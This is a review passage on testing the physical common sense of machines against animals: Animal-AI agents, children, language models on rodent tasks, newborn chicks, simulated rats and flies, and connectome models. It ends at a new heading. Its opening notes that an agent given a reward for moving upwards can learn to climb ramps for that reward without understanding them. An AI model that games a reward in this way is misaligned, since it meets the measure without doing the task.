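Denys Makoviichuk trained the winning agent, Trrrrr, by reinforcement learning, watching how it behaved on home-made tests and adjusting the training to fix its faults. One adjustment was a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps. This helped in several tests, but an agent can learn to climb ramps for that reward without learning what ramps are for.

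### When food rolls behind a wall

A pass on the hidden-food tests needs careful interpretation. Suppose a green ball rolls behind a wall, and the agent goes round the wall and gets it. The agent may know that the ball still exists when it is out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. But an agent that had forgotten the ball would also pass if it searched behind every wall it saw.

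Testers can use the arena's blue platforms to rule out this kind of searching. An agent can roll off a platform but can't get back on, so one that starts on a platform has to commit to one side or the other. An agent that guesses will then be right half the time, and has about a 1% chance of passing nine or more out of ten such tests.

The agent may still be using another shortcut, which is to go to the last place where it saw something green. This requires no understanding that the ball exists while hidden. Psychologists test for this shortcut in animals by moving the food again after it has disappeared. They put the food in one of three opaque cups and swap that cup with an empty one while the animal watches. An animal that goes to where it last saw the food picks the wrong cup.

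Experimenters can't swap cups in the middle of a test in the Animal-AI arena, so they have to build each variant into the layout. Crosby and colleagues describe a variant, based on experiments with young chicks, that has two walls, one of which is too small to hide the reward ball. If the ball disappears while the agent can't see where it went, it must be behind the larger wall.

An agent that always prefers large walls would pass this variant too. A tester could catch it by adding trials in which both walls are big enough and the ball was last seen rolling towards the smaller one. The large-wall rule fails these trials and the last-place rule fails the others, while an agent that keeps track of the ball can pass both. Another shortcut might pass all of these trials, but each variant makes the remaining shortcuts more contrived.

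### Children in the same arena

Beyret and colleagues wrote that people score close to 100% on the tests. Voudouris and colleagues checked this by turning 40 of the tests, four from each of the ten categories, into an online game for children aged six to ten. Their main comparison, between 52 children and 30 of the competition's agents, excluded any child or agent that had not learned to do the easiest tests.

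The children won 61% of the available points on average, and the agents 34%. The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, each scored about 49%. Children and agents did about equally well at fetching food in the open and choosing between rewards in plain view. The children did significantly better in the other eight categories, though tool use was hard for everybody. The children's average was below the average pass mark, so the tests were harder for people than the designers had thought. But each of the 40 tests was solved by at least six children, so none was impossible.

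The children had twice as much time as the agents, to allow for their slower reactions. They had also spent at least six years among real objects, which is much of the point of the comparison.

The agents also showed signs of relying on shortcuts. Their scores on a simple food-fetching test were very different when the walls and floor were an unusual colour, although the colour doesn't affect how to reach the food. Voudouris and colleagues found a second sign in two mazes that differed only in where the agent and the food started. Scores on one maze differed significantly from those on an earlier maze, but scores on the other did not. This is much weaker evidence, because the two results fell just on either side of the usual threshold for significance.

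### Language models take the controls

All these agents date from 2019 and were trained for the arena. In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the same 40 tests that the children had played to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three language models without that training. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands, such as to turn 45 degrees or go forward ten steps. The instructions explained what the objects were and gave tips on moving around.

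The models passed some of the tests in the first two categories, fetching food and choosing between rewards. They occasionally passed tests involving spatial reasoning, changed colours or hidden food. On tests involving obstacles, hidden food, counting and tools, they did about as well as the competition's ten best agents, but both groups passed very few of these tests. The models did not do better than those agents in any category, and the children did better than the models in all ten.

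Some of these failures probably had little to do with common sense. The models saw only one picture after each command, so a model that turned around in one command could miss food to its side. They often lined up almost correctly, rolled just past the food and had to come back. They could give at most 30 commands per test, whereas the children and the competition agents could adjust their course continuously. The children could also learn from one test to the next, while the models started each one afresh. A worked example didn't help the models consistently. GPT-4o improved in two of the three categories tested and Gemini got worse in two.

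These three models are now several generations old, and it isn't clear how today's models would do in the same arena. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, a 2025 paper that based its tests on early childhood development, found that models still struggled with objects and space in a simulated home. But results from 2026 on another set of animal tests are much better.

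*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine classic experiments on rats and mice into grids of text characters. The instructions didn't mention the goal, so the AI models had to find out by trial and error what earned a reward. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with an estimated 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for random moves. In one experiment, a maze with eight arms, four of which hold food, an animal has to remember which arms it has already visited. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial of this maze, while rodents succeed about 70% of the time and the best of the smaller, openly available models succeeded 10% of the time.

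The lead over rodents is less secure than it looks. Each model played every task in three views, and Bugaud counted only the best view for each task. The strongest models had just ten trials per view, so choosing the best one raises their scores by chance. A model with a true success rate of 80% in every view would score about 90% on average. Using only the view from above lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%. Bugaud estimated the rodents' figures from published learning curves, and no rodent took the tests in this form.

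Some of the tasks also changed when they became text. In the water maze, a mouse has to find a platform hidden under the surface, but the text version shows the platform as a visible symbol, and a simple program that reads the grid finds it every time.

Still, the results show that current models can remember where they have been and learn from rewards in an unfamiliar task. They do worse in the shuttle box, where a signal warns of an unpleasant event and the animal has to cross to the other side in time to avoid it. Most of the leading models succeeded in 10 to 40% of trials, compared with about 70% for rats. An older, smaller model reached 95%, so the task isn't beyond language models in general. Bugaud suggests the leading models may be too cautious about acting early.

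### What the arena leaves out

The agent in the Animal-AI arena never has to balance, grip or place a foot, and it can turn on the spot by an exact amount. The engineers who built Salto and ANYmal spent most of their effort on problems that this agent doesn't face. A high score would therefore be evidence of physical common sense but very little evidence of sensorimotor skill, and an embodied Turing test would require both.

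Beyret and colleagues deliberately made the body simple. Experimenters who test animals take some abilities for granted, such as moving and seeing, so that the result depends on the ability under study. A rolling ball cannot trip, but if a robot with legs failed a detour task, the experimenter would have to find out whether it had tripped or misjudged the route.

This is a good reason to use a simple body when testing what an agent knows. But some physical common sense concerns the body itself, such as knowing whether a branch will hold one's weight. In the arena, every agent has the same body, and most objects are coloured according to what the agent can do with them. Ramps are always pink and the platforms it can't climb are always blue, so an agent can learn what to climb without judging slopes or heights.

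*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) presents a version of the environment in which the agent has limbs. Researchers could give the same tests to the same kind of agent with and without limbs and measure how much lower it scored with them. If the score dropped sharply on detour tests but not on open ground, the limbs would be interfering with more than walking.

Early evidence suggests that even memory tasks are harder for a model when it controls a robot. The AI company Anthropic has tested leading language models as robot controllers. Newer models are getting better at making a four-legged robot stand, balance and walk, but they still fail at tasks that require them to remember a space reliably or track their own position. Opus 4.7 did not have this problem in the eight-armed maze, where a text map showed its position at every turn. A robot has to work out its position from a moving camera, as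 a rat does with its eyes.

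## Newborn chicks and machines raised in the same surroundings

Unlike the children who played in the Animal-AI arena, newborn animals have had no practice with real objects, yet some can already walk or hunt. Anyone who wants to build a machine that can do the same needs to know how much of that ability is present at birth, because this determines whether the machine mainly needs an equivalent of the animal's inherited wiring or the newborn's way of learning very fast.

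The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that much animal behaviour appears too early for learning to explain it. Spiders, for example, are ready to hunt from birth. His example of squirrels jumping between trees within months of birth is weaker, because they have had plenty of time to practise. The best evidence comes from closely related species of deer mice, which dig burrows of different lengths and layouts. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

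Natural selection should favour such head starts, since an animal that has to learn everything may die before it has finished. Learning is worth the risk when conditions change faster than inherited behaviour can evolve. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

### What fits in a genome

Zador then works out how much wiring a genome could specify. The human genome has about three billion bases. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most

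3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

or about 0.75 gigabytes. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is roughly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, even if genes did nothing else, so the genome must contain compressed rules for wiring. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size.

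The calculation shows that a genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it doesn't show that most behaviour is innate. One of Zador's own examples of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. A genome could easily hold an instruction like that, and all the skill would then come from practice. On its own, the genome's small size supports learning at least as well as it supports innate behaviour, and Patel used it to argue for learning against Karpathy. The case for innate behaviour needs other evidence, such as the deer mice.

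This calculation also applies only to large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points out that an animal's environment and chance events during development also shape its brain, so the rules don't fully determine the result.

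Zador and other researchers have tested whether a small set of rules can carry a skill. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of a much larger one. It takes the labels of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them. The aim is to find a genome G that minimises

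J = E₀(G) + γ · H(G)

where E₀ is the error that the large network makes before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome and γ sets how much size counts. In practice, the researchers chose a size and then reduced the error.

A network built from a genome 322 times smaller than itself read handwritten digits with 94% accuracy before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. A simulated cheetah ran properly from its first attempt, although its genome was only about five times smaller than its network. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, the cheetah ran badly at first but adapted within several hundred attempts. A cheetah with an exact copy of a trained network adapted much more slowly because it first had to unlearn odd tricks, such as sliding on its back.

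The cheetah supports Zador's idea that a small genome favours rules general enough to work in new conditions. The evidence is mixed on whether innate wiring also speeds up learning. On one set of photographs, networks with genomes started out more accurate than networks with random connections but improved no faster. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) found in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* that networks could learn rapidly after simulated natural selection.

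### One object in a white chamber

Chicks are good subjects for studying what a newborn can do, because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University uses chicks for controlled rearing, in which the researchers decide everything an animal sees from the moment it hatches.

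In 2013, Wood published an experiment in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then each lived alone in a white plastic chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other an unfamiliar one, while a camera recorded which screen the chick stayed near. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new.

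This was hard because the unfamiliar object always appeared from the angles at which the chick had seen its own object, as Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. On most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore looked more like what the chick remembered, pixel by pixel, than the right object did. Even so, 87% of the chicks recognised their object from new angles.

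Pak and colleagues then built a virtual copy of the chamber and raised 312 simulated chicks in it, which learned by reinforcement learning with an internal reward for seeing something new. A machine passes their "newborn embodied Turing test" if it behaves like the real chicks after the same upbringing. All the real chicks came to prefer their object to a blank screen, but only 37% of the simulated chicks did. 5% of the simulated chicks recognised the object from new angles, and 21% tended to choose the wrong object.

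It isn't clear how much of this was a failure of vision, because a machine might have recognised the object and still wandered off. A chick has an inborn urge to stay near its object, while a machine that is rewarded for seeing new things gains little by staying beside something it has seen all its life.

Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) largely removed this problem in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* by rewarding machines more when the object filled more of their view. Nearly all the machines then learned to approach the object. The new test was whether chicks and machines could tell an object from its background. Each one grew up with a single object turning in front of a single picture, and later had to recognise the object in front of other pictures.

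The chicks did well whatever backgrounds the screens showed. The machines had learned the object and its background as a single thing. When both objects were on the familiar background, or both were on new ones, the basic machines did no better than chance. Larger visual networks, a short-term memory and ten times as much training didn't solve the problem.

The machines' upbringing gave them no sign that the background was irrelevant, because it was there whenever the object was. Garimella and colleagues think that chicks use motion to tell the object from the background, since the object turns while the picture behind it stays still. They gave some machines a filter that responds only to changes in the image, but those machines failed too. Such a filter hides the background only while the viewer stands still, so it would have helped a moving machine much less.

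### Learning to see without having to act

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) returned to the 2013 experiment, but their networks did not have to act. They moved a camera around the virtual chamber to record what a chick could have seen, then trained networks on the images without labels. To score a network, they trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart, then tested the classifier on viewing angles that were not used to train it.

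Five kinds of convolutional network scored between 68.5% and 82.6% after training on 10,000 pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The best version reached 88.9%. Some of this accuracy came from the networks' built-in structure, since an untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%. But transformers, which lack that structure, also matched or outperformed the chicks after training.

The networks had help that the chicks did not, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. When it learned from only one range, scores fell but stayed well above chance. Most of the networks that learned from the order of the pictures also passed a version of the test with no labels.

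These networks generally did well or badly at the same angles as the chicks, which is better evidence of similar learning than a similar average score. Shared failures would also be a useful check. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, so a network that learns like a chick should also fail to recognise the drawings.

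In 2013, Wood concluded from the chicks' rapid learning that newborn brains have built-in machinery for recognising objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now think that a general ability to learn from how views change over time is enough. Their networks show that the chamber provided enough information to learn the skill, which removes the main reason for thinking it innate, though chicks may learn it differently.

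Both studies used the same chamber and the same chick data, which makes their results useful to compare. Networks that only had to see did about as well as the chicks, but few of Pak's machines, which also had to act, reached that level. Pak and colleagues suspect the problem lies in memory, decision-making and action.

### Objects that jump between screens

Chicks don't seem to learn everything about objects from what they see after hatching. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind another. Four more grew up in a world where the object reappeared from behind the same screen. If chicks learned only from the patterns around them, those in the first group should have come to expect the object to switch screens.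 After thousands of switches, all four still spent more time at the screen where the object had disappeared, as the second group did.

The groups were very small, and the chicks may simply have gone to where they last saw something move. An earlier experiment in the study partly addresses this. A screen slid in front of the object and carried it, hidden, to one side, and seven of eight chicks went to the correct screen. They can't have been going to where they last saw the object, but they may have been following the screen, which was the last thing to move.

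An online discussion of the study, *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, suggests a test that could separate these explanations. The chick's object would go behind one screen, and a different object would then move from behind that screen to behind a second one. A chick that follows movement should go to the second screen, while one that keeps track of its own object should stay at the first.

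Even if chicks expect hidden objects to persist, they may have learned this before hatching. Waves of activity spread across an embryo's retina long before its eyes open. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, rather like an object. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated chick retinal waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in newborn visual systems.

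An ability present at hatching can therefore still have been learned, from signals that the embryo generates. The simulation shows only that the waves are enough for a transformer to learn this structure, and a chick could still get it from wiring rules. Biologists could investigate this by altering the waves in the egg and then testing the chicks with hidden objects.

### Is evolution a kind of pretraining?

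One object can provide a great many pictures, which people often overlook when they contrast an animal that learns from one object with a network that needs millions of pictures. Pandey and colleagues (2024) count one image for every tenth of a second awake, which gives a chick about three million in its first week. Their networks had at most 80,000 pictures but went through them 100 times, for up to eight million viewings. By this rough count, the chicks and the networks needed similar amounts of visual experience.

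Deciding how to count what came before birth is harder. Zador describes evolution as a slow kind of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is the number of offspring and the data come from the lives of quadrillions of animals. A network that starts with random connections has to make up for both that evolution and an animal's lifetime of learning. The fair counterpart to evolution may then be large-scale pretraining, as Karpathy also suggests. In that case, an animal's few examples, like the young hawks' first flights to a distant perch, would measure only the final adjustment. Zador takes a similar view of learning within a lifetime, writing on one of his slides that "animal learning is no better than machine learning."

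If pretraining can do the same job as evolution, engineers may not need the wiring rules that Zador wants them to look for. Engineers can copy every connection of a pretrained network into a new one, whereas human parents pass on less than a gigabyte of genetic information. The simulated cheetah suggests that passing on less can sometimes help. *Model Connectomes* (Kotar and Tuckute, 2025) tried something similar with language. Its model inherited a wiring pattern from an earlier "evolution" stage, then trained on 100 million words and word fragments. It did as well as or better than two closely matched models.

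Garimella and colleagues tested whether pretraining would help in the chamber. They gave some machines visual networks pretrained on large collections of images or video. One of these networks was Segment Anything, a system for picking out objects. The machines with pretrained networks failed too. Parts of the networks separated the object from its background, but the machines didn't learn to use that information.

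This is evidence against pretraining vision alone. Evolution also shaped what chicks approach and how they move. Newly hatched chicks prefer face-like patterns and things that move by themselves. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a 2026 model in which several such preferences, each weak, guide an animal with no experience. The body may matter too. Samantha Wood (2026), who works on the same chick experiments, reports that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a general-purpose network controls a body already suited to its surroundings.

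A fairer test would pretrain the whole machine. One group of simulated chicks could learn to approach objects in thousands of virtual rooms before growing up in the one-object chamber. A second group would have no pretraining but a built-in rule that parts which move together belong to one object. If the first group matched the real chicks on new backgrounds, enough data could replace what evolution supplied. If only the second group did, researchers would have good reason to find out which rules chicks inherit.

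Researchers could also raise networks in the world where objects jump between screens. A network with random initial connections should learn to predict the jumps. One pretrained on ordinary video might keep predicting that objects will persist, as the chicks did, or it might change its predictions after a few thousand jumps. If its predictions changed, pretraining would have reproduced the chicks' expectation but not that expectation's resistance to change. Wood and colleagues speculate that this resistance comes from critical periods, after which some parts of the brain largely stop learning. Engineers could imitate a critical period by freezing part of the network after pretraining.

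## Simulated rats and flies

To pass the embodied Turing test, an artificial animal has to move like a real one. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of such models, points out that policies trained only by trial and error may produce unnatural movement. Researchers have therefore trained the most detailed simulated rats and flies to reproduce the recorded movements of real animals.

### A rat in a physics simulator

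*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated rat for studying how brains control movement. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* uses this kind of body, with 67 bones whose sizes are averaged from seven rats. A policy moves the body by setting 38 torques, or turning forces, at the joints.

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024, corrected in 2025), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained a network to make the simulated body reproduce real rats' movements. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, open-source version of the method. Cameras film a rat moving freely, and software locates points on its body in three dimensions. These points are on the rat's surface, but its joints are inside, so another program fits the simulated skeleton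 to the points. It alternates between estimating how far each point lies from the skeleton and estimating the joint angles that best match the recording. This produces a sequence of poses, but not the forces that caused them.

The network learns to produce those forces by reinforcement learning. At each step, one part receives the real rat's upcoming poses and compresses them into a short list of numbers. Another part combines this list with signals from the simulated body's sensors and sets the torques. The simulator then computes how the body moves. The reward depends on how closely the body follows the recording, minus a penalty for using energy.

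A network like this is an inverse dynamics model, which maps a desired movement to the forces that produce it. (It is the reverse of the forward model that hummingbirds may use.) For one limb swinging like a pendulum, the answer fits in a line:

τ = m · l² · α + m · g · l · sin θ

Here θ is the limb's angle from the vertical, α is the angular acceleration the movement requires, and τ is the torque. The limb's mass m acts at a distance l from the joint, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the mass doubles, the same movement takes twice the torque. A whole rat is much more complicated because its limbs pull on one another and the ground pushes back, so the network learns the mapping by practice.

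### Comparing the network with rats' brains

Many neuroscientists think that brains use inverse dynamics models too. Aldarondo and colleagues looked for signs of one in the dorsolateral striatum and the motor cortex, two regions that help control movement. They recorded neurons there while rats moved freely, then had the simulated rat perform the same movements. The network's internal activity predicted the neurons' firing better than features of the movement, such as joint angles, did.

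The 2025 correction fixed a programming error that had dropped some of the recorded spikes. The corrected recordings covered 2,654 neurons in the striatum and 1,177 in the cortex, up from 1,249 and 843. The conclusions stayed the same, and the effects were similar in size.

If these neurons only tracked how the body was moving, measurements of the movement should have predicted their activity about as well as the network did. The result therefore fits the idea that both regions help to turn intended movements into forces, but it is weaker evidence that they do the calculation themselves. The network's activity mixes the intended movement, the body's current state and the coming commands, so a region that merely received this mixture could resemble it as well. Researchers could learn more by strapping a small weight to a rat's foreleg, so that the same movement needed more force. The neurons'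 activity should then change as the network's does when the simulated leg gets heavier.

### How long the imitation lasts

Zhang and colleagues trained their simulated rat on five-second clips of walking, rearing and grooming. On clips not used in training, its body was typically about seven millimetres from the recorded position, or less than about 5% of a rat's length. They then ran it on 22 three-hour recordings from seven rats. Whenever the simulated rat strayed too far from the recording, they ended the episode and put it back in the correct pose. About 83% of episodes lasted at least two minutes. If episodes kept ending at that rate, half would be over in about seven and a half minutes.

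Two minutes is much longer than the five-second clips, and someone watching a video might well mistake the simulated rat's movements for a real one's. But the network constantly receives the real rat's next poses. The real rat decided when to rear or groom, and the simulated rat only has to reproduce the movements. Even a perfect score would be evidence of motor skill, not of an ability to choose what to do.

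Researchers can give the simulated rat tasks by keeping the part of the network that sets the torques and training a new network to send it instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated rat this way to run at a chosen speed and to climb out of a bowl-shaped pit. The maze study put its simulated rat in mazes where the goal moved or where the rat needed a detour or a shortcut. Researchers still set these tasks one at a time. Bence Ölveczky, who led the rodent project, said in Harvard Gazette's *Want to make robots more agile?* (2024) that a next step might be to let the virtual animal solve, on its own, tasks like those real rats face.

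### A fly that walks and flies

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, applied a similar approach to a much smaller animal. They dissected a female fruit fly, dissolved the soft tissue and photographed the pieces under a microscope. From these images they built a body of 67 rigid segments with 102 degrees of freedom, and they set its masses by weighing the parts of 52 flies. The simulated feet can stick to surfaces, and a simplified model of the air supplies the forces on the wings. The researchers tuned the air model until the fly could hover, and found that flight stayed stable when they changed the model's settings by 20%.

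Separate networks control flight and walking. Each receives steering commands for how the body should move and turn, and computes the wing or leg movements needed to follow them. The flight recordings came from a larger species of fruit fly and included 272 flights totaling 53 seconds, or about a fifth of a second each. Real flies steer with small changes to a basic wingbeat, so Vaxenburg and colleagues built that wingbeat in and trained the network to adjust it.

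On 56 flights that the network had not trained on, the simulated fly was typically within a quarter of a millimetre of the right position and five degrees of the right orientation. The training did not reward it for copying real wing movements, yet when it turned sharply, the small differences between its left and right wings were similar to those in real flies. That is a good sign that the simulated body is realistic, although the built-in wingbeat made the resemblance easier to achieve. Real flies also changed their wingbeat rate by up to 40 beats per second during manoeuvres, while the simulated fly changed its rate by about ten at most.

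The walking data were more plentiful, with 80 minutes of video in about 16,000 clips averaging 0.3 seconds. Like a real fly, the simulated fly kept more feet on the ground at low speed, an average of 3.9 at one centimetre per second and 3.1 at four centimetres per second. It also turned by taking shorter steps on the inside of the bend. But unlike a real fly, it adjusted the steps of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns.

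Vaxenburg and colleagues also gave the fly eyes with 32 by 32 pixels each. A new network learned to turn their images into steering commands, while the flight network stayed fixed. The fly learned to hold a set height over bumpy ground and to follow a winding trench without touching the sides. In both tasks, its height was typically off by less than half a millimetre. The bumps and bends were different on every flight, so it was not repeating a memorised route. The researchers compared these flights with the target height and speed, but not with real flies in the same trench.

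The simulated fly walks with its wings folded and flies with its legs frozen. These restrictions made training faster, but neither the walking network nor the flight network can take off or land. Like the simulated rat, the fly is moved by torques at its joints instead of muscles. Zhang and colleagues have extended their method to muscles that move a mouse's foreleg, and *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) describes using it to study how brain and body respond to physical constraints.

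### From a wiring map to a moving fly

The networks in these simulated animals have little in common with a real nervous system's wiring. Other researchers have started from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Two recent maps each cover a fruit fly's whole brain and its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord.

A connectome does nothing until somebody adds a model of how neurons behave. Many projects use one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, in which every neuron follows the same equation:

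τₘ · dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

The neuron's voltage v leaks back towards a resting value v₀ of −52 millivolts with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. Input g pushes v up or down and then fades. If v rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. A spike that arrives through n synapses raises or lowers g by 0.275 · n millivolts, depending on which chemical the sending neuron is thought to release. With these values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons need many inputs close together in time.

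The map supplies n. Shiu and colleagues guessed the figure of 0.275, which they applied to every synapse, choosing it so that tasting sugar would trigger feeding. Later successes with sugar are therefore less impressive than successes with anything else.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Human Progress described the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

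That is an overstatement. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a brain model that uses a real wiring map, but one without the nerve cord. The team picked a handful of neurons to control speed, turning, grooming and feeding, and set the strength of each neuron's effect by hand. The leg movements came from controllers trained to imitate real flies. Signals from the eyes reached the brain but hardly affected what the fly did. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

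Bing Brunton and colleagues connected a simulated worm's nervous system to the body of a simulated fly. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that turned the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. A trained network between brain and body can evidently compensate for having the wrong brain, so a convincing video of a walking fly is not evidence for a wiring map unless the fly walks worse with a scrambled map.

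### Does the wiring help?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They fixed a network's connections according to a fly's connectome and trained the rest, including each neuron's properties and the links to the senses and joints. The network first imitated the controllers that came with Vaxenburg's fly, then improved by reinforcement learning. They trained several other networks the same way, including an ordinary layered network and one in which the fly's connections were shuffled but each neuron kept the same number of connections.

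In the sharpest turns, the fly with the real wiring was off by 8.3 degrees on average, compared with 13.6 for the shuffled wiring and 13.9 for the ordinary network. It also did better at walking straight and learned to imitate in fewer updates. The real map included synapse counts and the shuffled one didn't, but a version of the real map without them still did better than all the alternatives.

This is close to the experiment that would show whether Zador or Sutton is right about innate structure. The circuits helped, but Jin and colleagues would have to train all the networks for much longer to find out whether those without the circuits catch up, as Sutton would expect.

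### A fly with no training at all

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, went further by using no training at all. They simulated the 172,433 mapped neurons with Shiu's published settings and connected them to a simulated body among walls and sources of odour. The fly reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% when its wiring was shuffled. When the researchers replayed the successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated start, with its senses off, it reached only 2%.

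It would be easy to conclude that the wiring knows how to track a smell. But the team wrote two rules by hand to link the network to the body, and one of them does the steering. In simplified form it is

turn towards the left = V · (odour on the left − odour on the right)

where V is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. The network supplies V, which amounts to whether the smell is worth approaching, and the rule works out which way to go. In a smaller arena with three sources, the shuffled fly reached an average of 0.1. When the researchers held V close to the normal fly's value, the same shuffled fly reached 2.55.

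Minnick and colleagues explain this themselves and don't claim that the connectome computes the turn. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt their system and also traced the navigation to the hand-written rule. In Muñoz Arias's own simulations, where the networks' steering neurons controlled the turning, a smell source 15 millimetres away did not steer the fly. This was a hard test, because the smell differed by less than 1% between the two antennae.

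The wiring does seem to produce the right V, since shuffling it cut V from 1.41 to 0.11. Minnick and colleagues also changed V through experience, by weakening certain synapses in the fly's memory centre whenever a punishment signal arrived while the fly was smelling an odour. All 20 flies approached the odour's source before this training, and none did afterwards. But they avoided it just as much when the punishment came with no odour, because most of the memory cells were firing anyway. The flies learned to connect the odour with the punishment only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

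### What the map can do alone

Muñoz Arias simulated the connectomes of a female and a male fly, and labelled every part that had to be added by hand or trained. Without any such additions or training, sugar made both flies extend their mouthparts. Pushing a leg joint made the leg push back. In the male's network, a push moved the joint 29 to 51% as far as in a limp leg, compared with 60 to 101% in shuffled networks, so the exact wiring matters for this reflex.

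But neither fly could stand. Their legs made some rhythmic but uncoordinated movements, and the flies tipped over. To make them walk, Muñoz Arias had to add an engineered controller that the network could only speed up, slow down and steer. Stable flight needed a trained policy.

This doesn't mean that flies have to learn to walk, because a connectome leaves out much of what evolution built in, including the strength of each synapse and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. It also omits the electrical connection between the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off and a leg muscle's motor neuron. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, the signal stopped there until they added the connection by hand. Anyone who wants to copy innate circuits into a machine, as Zador proposes, will have to find this missing information or replace it with training, as Jin and colleagues did.

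### Would any of them pass?

The simulated rat and Vaxenburg's fly are the strongest candidates so far, but only for a test of movement. A judge could compare the rat with a living one for a minute or two of walking, rearing and grooming. The fly's closest comparisons with living flies last less than a second. Neither simulation covers the range of behaviour that Zador and colleagues had in mind, since no simulated rat or fly yet switches between sleeping, hiding, exploring and looking for food as its needs change. Eon lists hunger, arousal and learning among the things its model largely lacks.

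Testing a simulated rat alongside live ones in an unfamiliar place would reveal the differences between them fastest. Researchers could put them in matching enclosures that none of them had seen, with food hidden in one corner, for an hour. They could compare where each animal went and when it stopped, then put them all back the next day and see which ones headed for the food. The simulated rat would need to combine a drive to eat, a memory of where the food was and the ability to choose its own movements.

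### No better robots yet

None of these projects reports a physical robot that works better as a result. The Harvard Gazette's headline advises readers who want more agile robots to "take a lesson from a rat", but the article says only that the simulated rat could be used to design better robot control. So far, ideas have mostly moved from robotics to animal simulation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, credit computer graphics and robotics with the method of training a network to imitate recorded movements.

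Hobbyists have been quicker to connect flies to machines. After the male fly's connectome came out in 2026, they posted videos of the simulated fly playing computer games and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind some of them and found that most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single track of the game and made little use of its visual input.

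*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a small walking machine controlled in a closed loop by 166,700 simulated fly neurons. The neurons receive input from a webcam and the machine's motion sensors. The simulated leg neurons set a speed for each side of the machine, and its mechanical linkages coordinate the legs. Running the same machine with the connections between neurons shuffled would test whether the fly's wiring makes it walk any better.

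## Robots trained on broad data without an animal model

Robots have improved a great deal without the help of simulated rats and flies, which haven't yet led to better robots. Many engineers now train one large policy on human demonstrations, video and simulation, without studying animals. If such policies become robust enough in the physical world, engineers may not need animals as guides.

### From pictures and words to movements

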